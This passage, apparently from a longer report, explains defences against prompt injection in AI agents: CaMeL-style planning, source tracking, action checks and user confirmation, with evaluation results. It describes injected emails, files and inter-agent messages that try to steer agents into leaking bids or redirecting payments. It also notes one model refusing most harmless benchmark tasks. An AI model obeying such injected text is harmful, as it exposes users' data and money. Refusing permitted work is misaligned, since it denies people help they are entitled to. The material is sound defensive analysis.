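An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the supplier's email under the name `mail` and attaches two tags, one for the sources of the text and one for the people who may read it. Here the first tag lists the supplier, and the second lists all the firm's staff, assuming the firm lets them all read suppliers' mail.

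On the second line, the interpreter passes the email to the reading model, which answers "Yes, unless the road closes". The interpreter stores this as `answer` and copies the tags across. In general, if a value comes from two others with sources $S_1$ and $S_2$ and permitted readers $R_1$ and $R_2$, its own tags are

$$S = S_1 \cup S_2, \qquad R = R_1 \cap R_2$$

A text that combines two others keeps every source of both, and only people who may read both originals may read it. For example, a text that combined the supplier's email with a bid open only to the manager and the director could go only to those two.

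The third line finds the foreman's address in a list the firm trusts. Before the fourth line runs, the interpreter checks a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". This policy might require that the recipient come from a trusted source and be allowed to read the whole body. The foreman meets both conditions, so the mail goes out. If the address had come from the email, the interpreter would have prompted the manager.

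Suppose the supplier's email contains a request for the firm's bids. The planning model never receives that text. The reading model does, but even if it follows the request, it can only return a bad answer. The interpreter still runs the same four lines, none of which opens a bid. At worst, the foreman hears Friday instead of Thursday.

The road closure is harder to handle. The planning model could have added a branch for fetching a page the supplier mentions, but the page's address would come from the email, so a strict policy would make the agent stop and ask before fetching it. Without the branch, the foreman reads "unless the road closes" and somebody has to look up the closure.

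### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain the two attacks that got through. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document described, a case CaMeL's designers place outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program wrongly counted the quotation as obeying the injected instruction.

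Later tests by He and colleagues also found no successful attacks on CaMeL, but they found greater drawbacks than earlier tests had. CaMeL lost about 20% of its usefulness and used about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Without policies, CaMeL completed 67% of harmless tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With policies, it completed 37.5% with each. The policies added little security in this test, where attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without them and none of 588 with them. Most of the protection came from planning first, because in about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the plan. Policies should matter more against an attacker who targets the data instead of the actions.

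Their own system, Randori, lets the planning model mark in advance which untrusted data the program may use. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the harmless tasks, and across three models only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The completion rates are based on only 16 banking tasks, so they have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

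Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents, with each agent protected by CaMeL without policies. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. In a separate test, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another, because an agent treats a message from its coordinator as a request from its user. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents stopped those attacks too, but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points.

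Agents that work by looking at a screen fit the design less well, since the planning model has to prepare for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. This version kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Policies are also hard to write for it, because a click might log the user in or delete a file depending on the screen, whereas "send mail" always means the same thing. Foerster and colleagues warn that false information on the screen can still make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan.

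CaMeL checks each policy only when the agent reaches the relevant call, which may be after an hour of paid work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it starts. If the firm requires the director's approval before any payment, *CaMeLoT* rejects a plan without that step and sends the planning model a description of the fault so that it can try again.

### Checking actions as they happen

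Other systems let the agent plan as it goes but check each action it proposes. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), the agent gets a reference number and a short summary of a protected file, such as a bid, but never the file itself. To send the bid, the agent proposes the action, and a policy engine approves or refuses that exact request. A separate program carries out an approved request only if nothing has changed since the approval. After a refusal, the agent may get a suggestion for a safer action, such as saving a draft.

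| System | What it checks | Attack results | Effect on harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw (Ma and Schmid) | Whether the action is exactly what the policy approved | Success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6% | Completion fell from 70.1% to 60.8% |
| PlanGuard (Gong and Deng) | Whether the call fits a plan made from the request alone | Success rate fell from 72.8% to 0% | 1.5% false alarms |
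| AttriGuard (He and colleagues) | Whether the agent would make the call if outside text had less influence | 0% success for fixed attacks, 6.6% for adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 | About 3% loss, twice the tokens |
| Argus (Kashyap and colleagues) | Whether the program's behaviour on the machine fits the request | Blocked 74.1% on average | 96.8% to 98.4% of usefulness kept |

These systems can't be ranked from the table because they faced different attacks. Argus has the weakest figure, but its test was demanding, with agents running real commands on a real machine. AttriGuard's two figures are the most informative. Its figure rose above zero when attackers knew the defence, though the defences He and colleagues compared it with did much worse, at 29.5% to 82%.

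*INFUSE* (2026) reports a contrary result for two controls outside the model: a CaMeL-style design and Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges. In tests with five models, neither measurably reduced successful attacks, while SecAlign training did. The researchers had adapted both controls to agents that work through a command line, and they limit their conclusion to those adaptations. An agent can do almost anything through a command line, which may be why the restrictions achieved so little. The "CaMeL-style" label doesn't guarantee protection, so an operator who buys such a product still has to test it.

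### Asking the manager

When software can't decide whether to take an action, it can ask the user to confirm. Confirmation suits the mail assistant fairly well because the manager knows what she wanted and can read a short draft on her screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect confirmation to be much harder by voice. They add that even a vigilant user could miss information concealed in a message.

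Users also become less vigilant when they are tired or see too many requests. Willison describes users who get so many that they start saying yes to everything, and notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for instance because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

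Kim and colleagues measured 1.5 alerts per task for Prompt Flow Integrity. At that rate, a manager who gives her assistant 20 tasks a day will see 30 alerts a day, or 7,500 in a working year of 250 days. If one of those alerts is for an attack, she has to notice it among 7,499 for legitimate actions.

Fewer and clearer approval prompts should help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a proposed action to the earlier steps and their combined consequence. For the mail assistant, the usual prompt would show the manager only a request to send an email. This screen might also show that the attachment is a bid the assistant opened a minute ago and that she has never written to the recipient.

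### Controls against threats

In this table, "blocks" means software stops the attack even if the model is completely fooled, provided the operator set up the control correctly.

| Control | Exfiltration | Unauthorised tool use | Privilege escalation | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools, narrower rights | Blocks if no private data or no way out remains, otherwise reduces | Blocks calls to missing tools | Reduces, since there is less to gain | Reduces |
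| Limits on destinations | Blocks delivery to places off the list | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Separate reading model | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves open |
| Planning before reading | Reduces | Blocks calls outside the plan | Reduces | Reduces, by limiting extra calls |
| Source tracking with policies | Blocks flows that a policy forbids | Blocks arguments that a policy forbids | Reduces | Leaves open |
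| Human confirmation | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves open |
| Spending caps | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open | Reduce the bill, but the job may still fail |

None of the controls in the last column blocks denial of service, because they can stop an action but can't make a job finish. A planted email that triggers a check may be enough to interrupt the morning's summary.

The table also omits a weakness common to every row. A message that says Friday instead of Thursday can still get through, because the supplier's email is a legitimate source for the delivery day and the manager will probably approve a message that looks normal. Ma and Schmid acknowledge a similar problem, in which a policy is too coarse to block an action on the wrong person or object. Checking a second source sometimes helps. Software could compare the account number on an invoice with the one the firm last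 paid, and somebody could phone the supplier to check the timber delivery.

Logs can reveal some of the remaining attacks, since David C expects attackers to need several tries and leave a series of failed tool calls.

### Will better models make strict limits unnecessary?

Under strict limits, agents complete fewer tasks, use more tokens and need more human attention, and somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, with two decades in application security, still finds Amazon's cloud permission system hard to work out. An office manager is unlikely to do better, so most firms will depend on the defaults their operator chooses.

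Better models have not yet been shown to remove the need for these controls. Meta says its rule is temporary and applies until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none of 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but they warn that the attacks may have been too weak. Anthropic's Opus 5 also looked safe until Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. Cautious models can refuse harmless work too. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, possibly because it detected a prompt injection test.

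How good a model has to be depends on what it could lose. If an agent receives $n$ planted messages a year, each works with probability $p$ and a success costs $L$, then a control that stops them all is worth its yearly cost $C$ when

$$npL > C$$

If the manager spends ten seconds on each of her 7,500 alerts, they take about 21 hours a year, or roughly £520 of her time at £25 an hour. Suppose there are 1,000 planted messages a year and one in 10,000 succeeds. If a successful attack costs £200, the expected loss is £20 a year, so she should switch the alerts off. If it costs £100,000, the expected loss is £10,000 a year, and the alerts are worthwhile unless the model fails less than once in about 190,000 planted messages. The alerts are worth less than this calculation suggests because she won't catch every attack, although attackers will also try harder for £100,000, which makes the alerts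 more useful.

Strict limits also hinder better models less. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL hindered the two strongest models much less than the others, because those two were better at writing a plan without seeing the data. An operator who upgrades the model may therefore have less reason to remove strict limits.
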